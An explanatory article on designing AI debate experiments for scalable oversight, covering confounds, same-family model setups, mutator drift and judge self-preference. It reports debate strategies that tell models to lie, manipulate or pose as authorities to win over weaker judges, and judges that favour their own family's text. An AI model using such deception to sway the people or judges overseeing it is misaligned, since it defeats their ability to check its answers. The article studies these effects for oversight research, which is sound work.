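# Experimental design for AI debate protocols: controlling for model identity, style and shared blind spots

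## What a debate experiment measures and which models take part

AI debate is a method for checking the answers of an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever checks them. Two language models argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the effort to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

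Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge directly. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by self-play, debating copies of themselves. The method depends on the empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

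"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where to go on holiday, with one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not everything that could be said about the two places. But because each side had every reason to choose its strongest reply, that line is also evidence about the arguments the judge didn't see.

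Irving and colleagues also gave the intuition a mathematical form by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. By checking one submitted argument, this judge can settle any question in the class NP. If two sides alternate for polynomially many moves, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger. The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally. Real models fall well short of that, so the result of an actual debate depends a good deal on which models take part.

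### One debate, and who takes part

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates on questions about the science fiction stories in QuALITY, a difficult reading comprehension dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two candidate answers and the passages the debaters quoted. A software tool marked the quotations that matched the text.

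In one debate, the question is who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. Both answers describe her as Eddie's friend and neighbour, who goes on a hike with him. Answer A adds that they prospect for radioactive ore, find nothing and have lunch. Answer B adds that he teaches her about isotopes on the hike. Debater A first quotes Eddie giving up the search and suggesting sandwiches. Debater B quotes Eddie's explanation of what happens inside an atomic pile, which sounds decisive. In the second round, A points out that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking what a radioisotope is. B responds with more of the same explanation. By the third round, B claims only that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge noticed the point about the dinner and chose A with 85% confidence. A judge who heard only B could not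 have known where in the story that quotation came from.

In this experiment the researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always had to defend a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead have one debater, the proposer, write its own solution to a programming or logic problem. The other debater, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. The judge then rules the solution correct or incorrect.

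Some studies add a mutator, a model that rewrites the debaters' instructions between rounds of selection, as Reedi, Gaven and colleagues did in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). Often a model also picks which version of a debater's argument the judge sees. Khan and colleagues had many of their debaters write several versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, picked the most persuasive one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 write four versions and pick among them itself. A different picker would send different arguments to the judge, but the results would still list the same debater.

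### The other kind of debate

"Debate" also refers to a cooperative procedure, usually called multi-agent debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the typical version, in which several models answer a question independently, read each other's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then vote. The models don't have to defend assigned sides, and there is no weaker judge whom a persuasive falsehood could mislead.

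The evidence about this procedure concerns whether discussion improves on voting. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1%, the best debating arrangement 73.8%, and a plain majority vote with no discussion 76.9%. These results count against discussion among equals, but they are very little evidence about whether a critic helps a judge who knows less than the critic.

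Researchers use the word "debate" for different protocols. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no accepted definition. One influential version requires the models to reach a common answer, another doesn't, and a third has a judge. The discussion below covers debate before a judge.

### What researchers compare debate with

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, the baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A single consultant argues unopposed for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much text per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right to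 a person who can't tell whether it is right.

Consultancy with assigned answers is a rather easy baseline to beat, since it forces half the consultants to argue for something false. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given. Judges in the open setup found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues made open consultancy their main baseline because the assigned version is easy to beat.

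Direct question answering removes the arguments altogether, and the judge answers alone. On reading tasks it comes in two versions, with and without the story, which give a rough ceiling and floor. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Khan and colleagues measured 48% without the story, 54% with a consultant, 76% with a debate and 92.5% with the story itself. They express the gain as a share of the gap:

share of gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − accuracy without the story) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without the story)

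For debate, this is about 60%. A debate that beats consultancy but does worse than the judge working alone has not helped the judge, so the judge-alone baseline matters at least as much as the consultancy baseline.

### Win rate and judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues write a match as (D₁, D₂, J): two debaters and a judge, over N questions. The win rate of the first debater is

ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) = (number of questions on which J picks D₁'s answer) / N

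The win rate measures persuasion, so researchers can use it to compare debaters without knowing the right answers. But some answers are easier to defend than others, and true ones usually have an advantage, so the researchers have the debaters swap sides and average D₁'s win rates from the two rounds. An average above one half means that D₁ persuades this judge more often than D₂.

Judge accuracy does need the right answers:

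α(D₁, D₂, J) = (number of questions on which J picks the right answer) / N

Win rate and judge accuracy can differ widely. Suppose that D₁ wins 90% of its debates against D₂ when it defends the right answer and 70% when it defends the wrong one. Its average win rate is 80%. The judge is right in 90% of the first set but only 30% of the second, so average judge accuracy is 60%. The judge responded in large part to the difference in the debaters' skill.

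This is why Khan and colleagues define a debater's judge accuracy as α(D, D, J), measured in debates between two copies of the same model. The copies are equally skilled, and any preference the judge has for the model's style applies to both sides. Win rate is useless in self-play because each copy must win half the time once they have swapped sides. So standard practice is to measure win rates in cross-play, between different debaters, and accuracy in self-play.

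Speaking order needs to be controlled as carefully as side assignment. Model judges often favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second, and in a debate with alternating turns the last speaker gets a rebuttal that nobody answers. Khan and colleagues had the judge read every debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. Reedi and colleagues played each match in all four combinations of side and order. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, and concluded that placing the answers at random is enough.

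Accuracy can also mislead when the proposer writes its own answers, because a judge who approves everything scores well if most of those answers are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and gives the two scores equal weight.

### Two ways to make a judge weaker

Debate is meant for a judge who is weaker than the debaters. Experimenters can either hide the source text from the judge, which creates an information asymmetry, or show the judge everything and choose a judge model that is less capable than the debaters.

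The results depend heavily on whether the debaters can see information that the judge can't. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and tried four judges. On reading tasks with a hidden article, debate beat direct question answering without the article for every judge except the weakest, Google's small Gemma 7B. On tasks where the judge could see everything, such as mathematics and logic, the advantage mostly vanished. GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did better alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the wider literature, that debate helps the judge little when there is no asymmetry in knowledge. Elasky and colleagues are a partial exception. With the full problem and solution visible, their critics raised macro-F1 over consultancy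 in three of five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two.

Neither method imitates a person supervising a superhuman system very well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind document, notes that hiding text leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas future systems will probably also surpass their judges at reasoning and persuasion. Using a less capable model as the judge captures more of that gap, but the model may be too weak to follow the arguments, in which case its verdicts are mostly noise.

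The methods also differ in which models they require. Hiding the text lets an experimenter use one model for every role, while weakening the judge requires a second model. The convenient choice is a smaller or older model from the debater's family. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debater and judge came from the same developer.

### Protocol effects, model effects and confounds

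The outcome of a single debate can be written as

Y = f(P, D₁, D₂, J, q)

where P is the protocol, D₁ and D₂ are the debaters, J is the judge and q is the question. Y might be 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong. (In consultancy one debater's place is empty.) Let M stand for the whole cast of models, and let F(P, M) be the average of Y over a fixed set of questions. Then, for two protocols P and P′ and two casts M and M′:

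- protocol effect = F(P′, M) − F(P, M): the rules change and the models stay
- model effect = F(P, M′) − F(P, M): the models change and the rules stay
- interaction = [F(P′, M′) − F(P, M′)] − [F(P′, M) − F(P, M)]: the protocol effect with the new models minus the protocol effect with the old ones

A confound is a second factor that changes together with the one under study, so that the data can't separate their effects. Suppose one team tests consultancy with last year's models and reports 62% judge accuracy, and another team tests debate on the same questions with this year's models and reports 74%. The 12-point difference could come from the protocol, the models, or both. Neither team tested debate with last year's models or consultancy with this year's, and very different results in those two experiments would fit the reported numbers equally well.

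| Consultancy, new models | Debate, old models | Source of the 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 62% | The models alone |
| 62% | 74% | The rules alone |
| 62% | 62% | The interaction: debate helps, but only with the new models |

More questions would not help. Both teams could measure their own number to a tenth of a point and the ambiguity would remain.

Michael and colleagues tested all four combinations of protocol (debate or consultancy) and debater (skilled humans or GPT-4), with human judges throughout. With human debaters, judges' accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4, it was 78% and 80%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore +10 points with human debaters and −2 with GPT-4, an interaction of 12 points. Each combination had only 76 to 154 sessions, so the interaction has a standard error of roughly 8 points and could be due to chance. The team also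 added the consultancy and GPT-4 conditions partway through, while the pool of participants was changing. The effect of debate can also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but brought weaker models no comparable gain in most settings.

Comparisons between published studies usually resemble the invented case. Motger and colleagues, writing about cooperative debate, count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any set-up and call comparison across studies unreliable when papers leave those decisions implicit. The same problem affects debate before a judge. Elasky and colleagues decline to reconcile the large gains in Khan and colleagues with the weaker ones in Kenton and colleagues, because the protocols, tasks and judges all differ. Their own design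 also has a confound, which they acknowledge in part. They used openly available models for the programming problems and stronger commercial models for the much harder logic puzzles, so the task changes whenever the class of model does. Kenton and colleagues made comparison with Khan and colleagues easier by including QuALITY among their tasks and GPT-3.5 among their judges. But their debaters are Gemini models, while Khan and colleagues mostly used GPT-4-Turbo, Claude and Mixtral, so a difference in accuracy on that one shared task could still come from the debaters.

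## Filling every role from one model family

The simplest way to keep differences between developers out of an experiment is to take every model from the same developer. Reedi and colleagues did this, using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models as debaters, mutator and judge "to minimize cross-model confounds". They wanted to know whether debating instructions carry over better to new questions when they win debates or when they help the judge reach the right answer. Their experiment is a good test case because it includes a mutator and the paper prints the instructions for every role.

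### How DebateQD works

The DebateQD algorithm changes prompts but not the models' weights. "QD" stands for quality-diversity, a search method that keeps several kinds of solution and improves each kind separately. Here the solutions are strategies, short texts that the algorithm inserts into a debater's instructions.

The search begins with 35 strategies, five in each of seven categories: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. Some of the seeds are rather odd. "You use logical deduction to win debates" belongs to rationality, "You're god" to authority and "You lie" to deception. In the persuasion arm, each of the 20 generations goes like this:

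1. The strategies enter a Swiss tournament, in which each one plays the closest-ranked opponent it hasn't yet met. For 35 strategies this takes six rounds and about 100 matches, where a full round robin would take 595.
2. In each match, two copies of the model, each following one strategy, debate QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. The instructions limit each argument to 150 words.
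3. The judge must answer "1" or "2". The algorithm records the probability that the judge model gives to each answer, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.
4. The algorithm turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use to rank players.
5. The lower half of each category drops out. In the inept category the upper half drops out instead, which makes it a control where the strategies should get worse.
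6. The mutator reads the surviving strategies and writes new ones for the same category.

The persuasion arm gives each strategy its own rating. If strategies i and j have ratings R_i and R_j, the expected share of debates that i wins is

E_P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time.

The truth arm rates teams of two strategies. The teammates still argue opposite sides, but they share a rating T_ij, and their opponent is in effect the question, which has a difficulty rating Q_k. The chance that the judge answers question k correctly is

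E_T(ij, k) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q_k − T_ij)/400))

A team does well when the judge is right, regardless of which teammate loses. In both arms, the algorithm chooses the ratings that minimise the average squared difference between expected and observed results.

After the last generation, the researchers took the 15 highest-rated entries from each arm and computed

generalisation gap = accuracy on training questions − accuracy on test questions

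A large positive gap is the usual sign of overfitting: the entries suit the questions that selected them and do worse on new ones.

### Ten conditions for persuasion, two for truth

The experiment covered three model sizes (7, 32 and 72 billion parameters) and four sizes of question set, each with equal numbers of training and test questions. The gaps below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number in the last column means persuasion did better.

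| Model | Questions | Persuasion gap | Truth gap | Persuasion − truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3 | −2.27 [−5.28, 1.19] | 11.67 [3.33, 18.89] | −13.94 |
| 7B | 5 | −2.77 [−5.73, 0.31] | 4.67 [−0.11, 8.67] | −7.44 |
| 7B | 10 | −1.08 [−2.10, −0.14] | 4.75 [0.33, 9.08] | −5.83 |
| 7B | 100 | −0.37 [−0.84, 0.08] | 0.22 [−1.68, 2.12] | −0.59 |
| 32B | 3 | 1.52 [−0.23, 3.12] | 3.33 [−3.89, 11.11] | −1.81 |
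| 32B | 5 | −1.92 [−3.62, −0.03] | 0.00 [−7.33, 7.67] | −1.92 |
| 32B | 10 | 0.04 [−0.22, 0.27] | 2.45 [1.81, 3.12] | −2.41 |
| 32B | 100 | −0.29 [−0.65, 0.09] | −1.90 [−3.23, −0.48] | +1.61 |
| 72B | 3 | −7.11 [−8.54, −5.73] | 2.59 [−2.22, 7.41] | −9.70 |
| 72B | 5 | −2.27 [−3.57, −1.07] | −6.00 [−9.00, −3.00] | +3.73 |
| 72B | 10 | −0.71 [−1.35, −0.16] | 2.33 [0.17, 4.42] | −3.04 |
| 72B | 100 | −0.41 [−0.69, −0.12] | 2.77 [2.03, 3.42] | −3.18 |

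Truth has the lower gap in two conditions, 32B with 100 questions and 72B with five. Reedi and colleagues describe the benefit of persuasion at 72B as consistent across question sets, but the five-question result contradicts this. *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiment, reports that persuasion's advantage is statistically significant in eight conditions. A rough check that treats the two intervals in each row as independent gives seven. By the same check, both results that favour truth are also significant.

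The intervals leave out most of the uncertainty that matters. They come from resampling the 15 top entries, so they measure how much those entries differ from one another, but not how much the result would change with other questions or a second run of the whole evolution. Nine of the twelve conditions use ten training questions or fewer. With three questions, accuracy changes by 33 points if the verdict on one question flips for every entry.

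Counting a negative gap as better than no gap is also odd. At 72B with three questions, the persuasion entries did 7.11 points better on the test questions than on the training questions, most likely because the test questions were easier. If the gap closest to zero counted as best, persuasion would lead in nine conditions instead of ten, though not the same ones.

A more serious problem is that the truth arm selects its entries by training accuracy, and the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Suppose that every team had a true accuracy of 60%. The top 15 on three training questions would have been lucky, so they would score well above 60% on those questions and about 60% on new ones. A gap would appear even though no strategy had become more brittle. Persuasion selects on winning, so luck inflates its training accuracy less. If luck is the explanation, the truth gap should shrink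 as questions are added. It does at 7B, from 11.67 to 0.22, but not at 72B. Test accuracy alone would be a better basis for choosing between the objectives, and on that measure Reedi and colleagues claim only that persuasion frequently matches or exceeds truth.

### Did only the objective change?

The appendix to Reedi and colleagues' paper shows that several other things changed along with the fitness rule. They present the comparison as changing only that rule, and conclude that the objective causes the difference in generalisation.

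The mutator gets different instructions in the two arms. For persuasion, it must write one prompt that is as persuasive and interesting as possible, in no more than 200 words. For truth, it must write a pair of prompts that make the team more truth-seeking. It has no word limit, and it gets an instruction to think step by step. So the mutator pushes each population towards its objective before any selection happens. Even if the survivors were chosen by coin toss, the truth arm would fill up with prompts about truth-seeking. (The persuasion template also asks the mutator to explain why its prompts "achieve the most truthful answer possible", apparently a leftover from the other template, which blurs the contrast further.)

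Wording like this can matter a lot. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a language model rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and varied only the sentence that asked for the rewrite. One wording led to fewer than 10 distinct programs and another to more than 250. Similar-looking sentences could give very different results.

The two arms also select different units. The persuasion arm selects individual strategies by their own results against a range of opponents. The truth arm selects pairs, so a weak strategy can survive because it has a good partner, and the mutator then imitates both. The truth arm also removes competition, since teammates gain nothing from beating each other. A difference between the arms could therefore come from the use of right answers, from cooperation, or from the noisier selection of pairs. The paper's conclusion is about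 competitive pressure in particular, but this design can't isolate its effect.

The final measurement may differ too. The paper defines the gap by accuracy, but Reedi describes a last round robin that measured persuasion by win rate and truth by accuracy. Win rates would make the comparison meaningless, because they average 50% across a round robin whatever the questions are. Some published persuasion gaps are far from zero, so accuracy is the more likely measure.

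A cleaner version would make the fitness rule the only difference between the arms. Both arms would use the same neutral instruction, such as "write a new strategy in the same category as these," and score each strategy individually. The score would be the strategy's win rate in one arm and the judge's average accuracy across all of that strategy's debates in the other.

### What one family controls

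None of these problems comes from the choice of models, which the design controls as intended. At each size, both arms use the same models, so differences between developers can't explain why one arm has the smaller gap.

But that would be just as true if both arms had used a Qwen debater, a Llama mutator and a Mistral judge, so it doesn't depend on whether the models come from the same family.

Using related models has some advantages. As in any self-play, the judge's stylistic preferences apply equally to both debaters. Comparing the 7B and 72B models doesn't also compare two developers, although it does seem to change every role at once, so a difference between sizes could come from the debaters, the mutator or the judge. One openly available model on one set of machines can also run the whole experiment.

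An experiment that uses only one model family can't show whether the effect of the objective depends on the family. Reedi and colleagues compared the truth and persuasion objectives using only Qwen models, so another family might not show the same difference. They acknowledge this limit and attribute it to a lack of computing power.

The clearest example of this risk comes from Qwen 2.5 itself. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model is normally rewarded for correct answers. When researchers assigned rewards at random, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar split with the later Qwen3-8B. A laboratory that had only Qwen models could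 easily have concluded that models learn mathematics from random rewards.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributes it to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. There is good evidence for this. Given the first 60% of a problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Another explanation is that the training method amplifies a habit of reasoning in code that Qwen already had. A third is that stronger models benefit whatever their family, which is supported by gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

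These experiments show that a large effect found within one model family can be absent from most other models. They don't show that DebateQD's result is peculiar to Qwen, because they trained the models' weights on mathematics, whereas DebateQD rewrites prompts for reading tasks. Contamination could matter for DebateQD as well. QuALITY dates from 2022, so the judge may have seen its stories in training, but the protocol assumes a judge with no knowledge of them. Having the judge answer without any arguments would test for this and take little compute.

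Using one model family is therefore sensible for a first comparison between two objectives, where the aim is to see whether there is any effect. But results from one family only weakly support the claim in the paper's title, which is about language models in general.

### How the mutator and the judge can drift together

Sharing a family creates a further problem when the experiment uses debate scores to select the strategies that shape the next generation. The Qwen mutator tends to write strategies in the phrasing that Qwen models produce most readily. A Qwen debater turns each strategy into arguments, and a Qwen judge scores them. If the judge slightly favors arguments that sound like its own family, strategies that produce such arguments survive a little more often, the mutator imitates the survivors, and the next generation starts closer to the family's usual style. Over 20 generations,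 a preference too small to notice in one debate could shape the whole population of strategies.

The judge reads only the arguments, not the strategies, so any such drift can reach it only through the debaters' text. The ratings alone wouldn't expose the drift, because a strategy can gain rating points either by suiting the judge's preferences or by producing better arguments. Reedi concedes more generally that the method assumes neutral judges and that systematic bias could undermine the optimisation.

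Some evidence suggests that selection reflected more than the judge's taste. With the 7B model and ten questions, a strategy's rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy on the test questions (r = 0.892). But the correlation covers all the categories, so it may mostly reflect the gap between terrible strategies and decent ones, and both quantities depend on the same judge. In the 7B run with 100 questions, rationality led for most of the evolution, but deception overtook it in the last two generations, which is not what one would hope for from a judge that rewards sound argument.

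The strategies also changed in a way that could be a symptom of drift. With the 72B model, three questions and the persuasion objective, the average rationality strategy grew from about 10 words to more than 200, past the limit in the mutator's instructions. The fastest growth came in the first four generations. The language also became more complex, and emotional appeal was the category with the smallest change. Reedi and colleagues offer three explanations:

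- Longer strategies can hold more specific and more useful instructions.
- Model judges tend to favour longer text, so strategies that lead to longer arguments may win more.
- Models that rewrite text over and over may pull it towards a characteristic length, whether or not length helps.

Only the first two explanations involve selection. The 150-word limit on arguments should weaken the second. However, the limit seems to be only a request in the prompt, since the decoding settings allow far longer answers.

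The paper's example from the deception category fits the third explanation best. By generation 15, four of the five strategies shown were long paragraphs that open with nearly the same words, "To convincingly win this debate", and instruct the debater to pose as a leading authority. They were rated 619 to 645. The fifth, rated 628, was an unchanged seed, "You try to manipulate". If four words do about as well as a paragraph, selection for length must have been weak there, and the mutator probably caused most of the growth. One category isn't much evidence. The inept category would be a better test, because selection there favours strategies that lose. If its strategies grew as fast as the others, winning can't explain the growth.

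Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied this kind of pull without any selection. They passed 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 rewrites, using six models, and fitted a line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

When s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves every text towards the same value, l = I / (1 − s), which the paper calls an attractor. As an invented example for length, if I = 120 words and s = 0.4, then l is 200 words. Even without pressure from a judge, a 10-word text grows to 124 words, then 170, then 188, and a 400-word text shrinks towards 200.

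The attractor's location depends on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Attraction was also stronger under freer instructions, such as to "take inspiration" from a text, than under instructions to paraphrase it. DebateQD's mutator gets almost exactly that freer instruction. Perez and colleagues didn't test a Qwen model, so whether Qwen would lengthen or shorten texts is a guess, but the growth in DebateQD is consistent with an attractor at around 200 words.

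### Rescoring with another family's judge

The easiest way to check for drift is to have a judge from another family score the final strategies. In DebateQD, the judge only reads finished transcripts, so the researchers could give the saved transcripts to a new judge without rerunning any debates. They should compare the ranking of the strategies and the difference between the arms under each judge, rather than the level of accuracy, which would change anyway if the new judge were more capable.

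Several studies of prompt optimisation outside debate have filled every role from one model family. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used one Llama 3.3 model both to guide the search and to score the result, then rescored saved outputs for ten prompts from its own method and ten from a rival. Its method led by 0.18 points under the original judge and stayed ahead under every judge from another family. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the gain on 12 tasks was larger under an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8 (0.129), than under the family's own judge (0.069).

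Rescoring with a different judge can change which model ranks first. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for conversational assistants, kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the judge. A GPT-5.4 judge ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first, while judges from Anthropic and Moonshot ranked Qwen3.5-397B first.

A small gain under a new judge may have more to do with how strict the two judges are than with any family resemblance, so two or three outside judges are safer than one. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) optimised prompts for one judge and scored them with another. For all four models tested, prompts carried over better from the lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, to the strict one, DeepSeek-V3, than the other way. For the largest model, the gain was 12.06 points from lenient to strict and 5.77 points from strict to lenient.

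Rescoring also happens after selection, so it can show that the final strategies owe some of their rating to the Qwen judge, but not which strategies a different judge would have kept in generation three. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which optimised prompts for ethical reasoning, repeated the optimisation under a judge from another family. For outputs from Claude Haiku, the gap between the main judge's scores and those of a third family's judge fell from 0.80 to 0.46. The paper suggests that an optimiser learns its own family's interpretation of the scoring rules along with the rules themselves. It has no data from other kinds of task.

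### Replacing only the mutator

A second check is to rerun the evolution with the same Qwen debaters and judge but a mutator from another model family, so that Qwen's phrasing no longer enters through the mutator. If the strategies grow to a different length and the difference between persuasion and truth disappears, the original result depended on the mutator. If the difference remains, shared preferences between mutator and judge are unlikely to explain it, although the debaters and judge still come from the same family.

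But a new mutator brings new abilities as well as a new style. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 15 models into the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, two of which were prompt optimisation. Models that did equally well without search often had very different results after 30 generations. The best predictor of those results was how often a model's rewrite improved on the text it started from. When a model that was worse at this wrote part of each generation, results fell sharply on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt optimisation.

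A replacement would therefore ideally produce rewrites that improve on their parents about as often as Qwen's do, not just have similar general ability. The researchers can measure this in a short trial run. They could also use two replacements, one better and one worse than Qwen by that measure. If both change the result in the same direction, skill is unlikely to be the reason.

Qwen debaters might also follow another family's prompts less well, though this seems a smaller concern. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), models solved chess puzzles with prompts optimised for a different model. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Accuracy fell often enough that it is worth testing a few strategies on the debaters first.

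### Taking selection away

The third check tests how much of the improvement depends on selection. Reedi and colleagues use a baseline called StaticGen, in which a model sees three sample strategies from each category and writes 385 new ones, as many as a full evolutionary run produces. The model never sees its own earlier output, and no strategies are eliminated.

Excluding the inept category, DebateQD's strategies had an average rating of 544, compared with 412 for StaticGen's. By the Elo formula, a lead of that size means winning about 68% of debates. DebateQD's strategies were also more varied, with an average distance of 0.366 between them, compared with 0.296 for StaticGen's. So DebateQD does more than sample the model's first ideas. But both results depend on measurements from the same model family, since a Qwen judge decided the debates and a Qwen embedding model measured the distances.

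StaticGen also leaves out both selection and repeated rewriting, but the attractor explanation concerns only the rewriting. One more condition would separate their effects. In it, the mutator would still rewrite for 20 generations, but the survivors would be drawn at random.

| Condition | Model writes new strategies | Repeated rewriting | Selection by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seeds | no | no | no |
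| StaticGen | yes | no | no |
| Random survivors | yes | yes | no |
| DebateQD | yes | yes | yes |

Comparing StaticGen with random survivors shows the effect of rewriting alone, and comparing random survivors with DebateQD shows the added effect of selection. If strategies also reach 200 words when survivors are chosen at random, the judge's preference for length isn't needed to explain the growth.

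Gurkan and colleagues ran this kind of control on programs, accepting every valid rewrite. In 87% of their main set of chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures in 300 steps, while random edits to the same programs produced about 143. Results varied widely across the seven models they compared. One Claude model kept producing a single structure, while a GPT-5 Mini model with reasoning switched on produced as many as 225. They ran each model only once per instruction, and programs in a tiny artificial language may not behave like debating advice. Still, the range is wide enough that each new mutator needs its own random-survivor run, even if one has already been done with Qwen. A judge from outside the family should also rate the strategies from every condition. Otherwise, the apparent benefit of selection could just be that the selected strategies score well with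 Qwen.

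## Judges that favour their own model family

Rescoring with an outside judge is worthwhile only if judges favour text from their own family. This is hard to measure, because a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate favouritism from quality. The experiment contains no debates, but the same reasoning applies to them.

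### Every judge on every pair

Models from four openly available families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 open-ended prompts from three standard chatbot test sets. A judge from each family then compared the answers two at a time and picked the better one. Four families make six pairs, and every judge saw every pair in both orders:

194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

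An answer scores 1 if the judge picks it in both presentation orders, 0 if the judge rejects it in both, and one half if the winner changes with the order. The winner changed in 55.4% of pairs, so any favouritism could show up only in the rest.

Let P(j, c) be the average score that judge family j gives to candidate family c. Each comparison divides one point between two candidates. On each prompt a judge therefore gives out six points, and each candidate takes part in three comparisons, so a judge's four averages always add up to 6/3 = 2. Their mean is 0.5 however strict or generous the judge is, and each average breaks down as

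P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the strength of candidate c according to the whole panel, and γ_jc is the extra support that judge j gives to c. The b terms sum to zero across candidates, and the γ terms sum to zero across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate.

The obvious test for favouritism stays within one judge's row. It compares the judge's score for its own family with its average score for the other three:

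row score = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other candidates = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

The factor of 4/3 appears because the other three candidates must average −(b_f + γ_ff)/3 for the row to sum to zero. The b_f term is a problem because a judge from a strong family gets a high row score just for recognising good answers.

Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate fixed and change the judge:

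column score = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges = (4/3)γ_ff

Every judge in this comparison is scoring the same answers, so b_f appears in both terms and drops out.

| Family | Own judge's score | Other judges' score for the same answers | Row score | Column score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
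| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(The row scores for Llama and Gemma follow from the fact that each row adds up to 2.)

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and everyone else's 0.460 on average, a difference of 0.160. The other three judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, at 0.544, so only 0.076 is particular to the Qwen judge. The Yi judge had the same lift of 0.076 over the other judges, who gave Yi's answers only 0.421. Its own scores don't reveal this lift because Yi's answers were the weakest, and it still scored them slightly below the rest.

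Across the four families, the average lift is 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The row scores have the same average because the b terms cancel. The row method therefore gets the average bias for the whole panel right but assigns the bias to the wrong families.

### Could better answers still explain it?

Awuni and colleagues checked for differences in quality in a second way, with a regression that predicts a judge's support for an answer. Coming from the judge's family multiplied the odds of support by 1.31, a coefficient of 0.270 in log-odds. If quality were the real cause, the coefficient should have shrunk once the regression included each candidate's strength, the length of its answers and their similarity in style to the judge's. It rose slightly, to 0.301. (It did fall by 61% when the regression included how predictable the judge model found each answer.)

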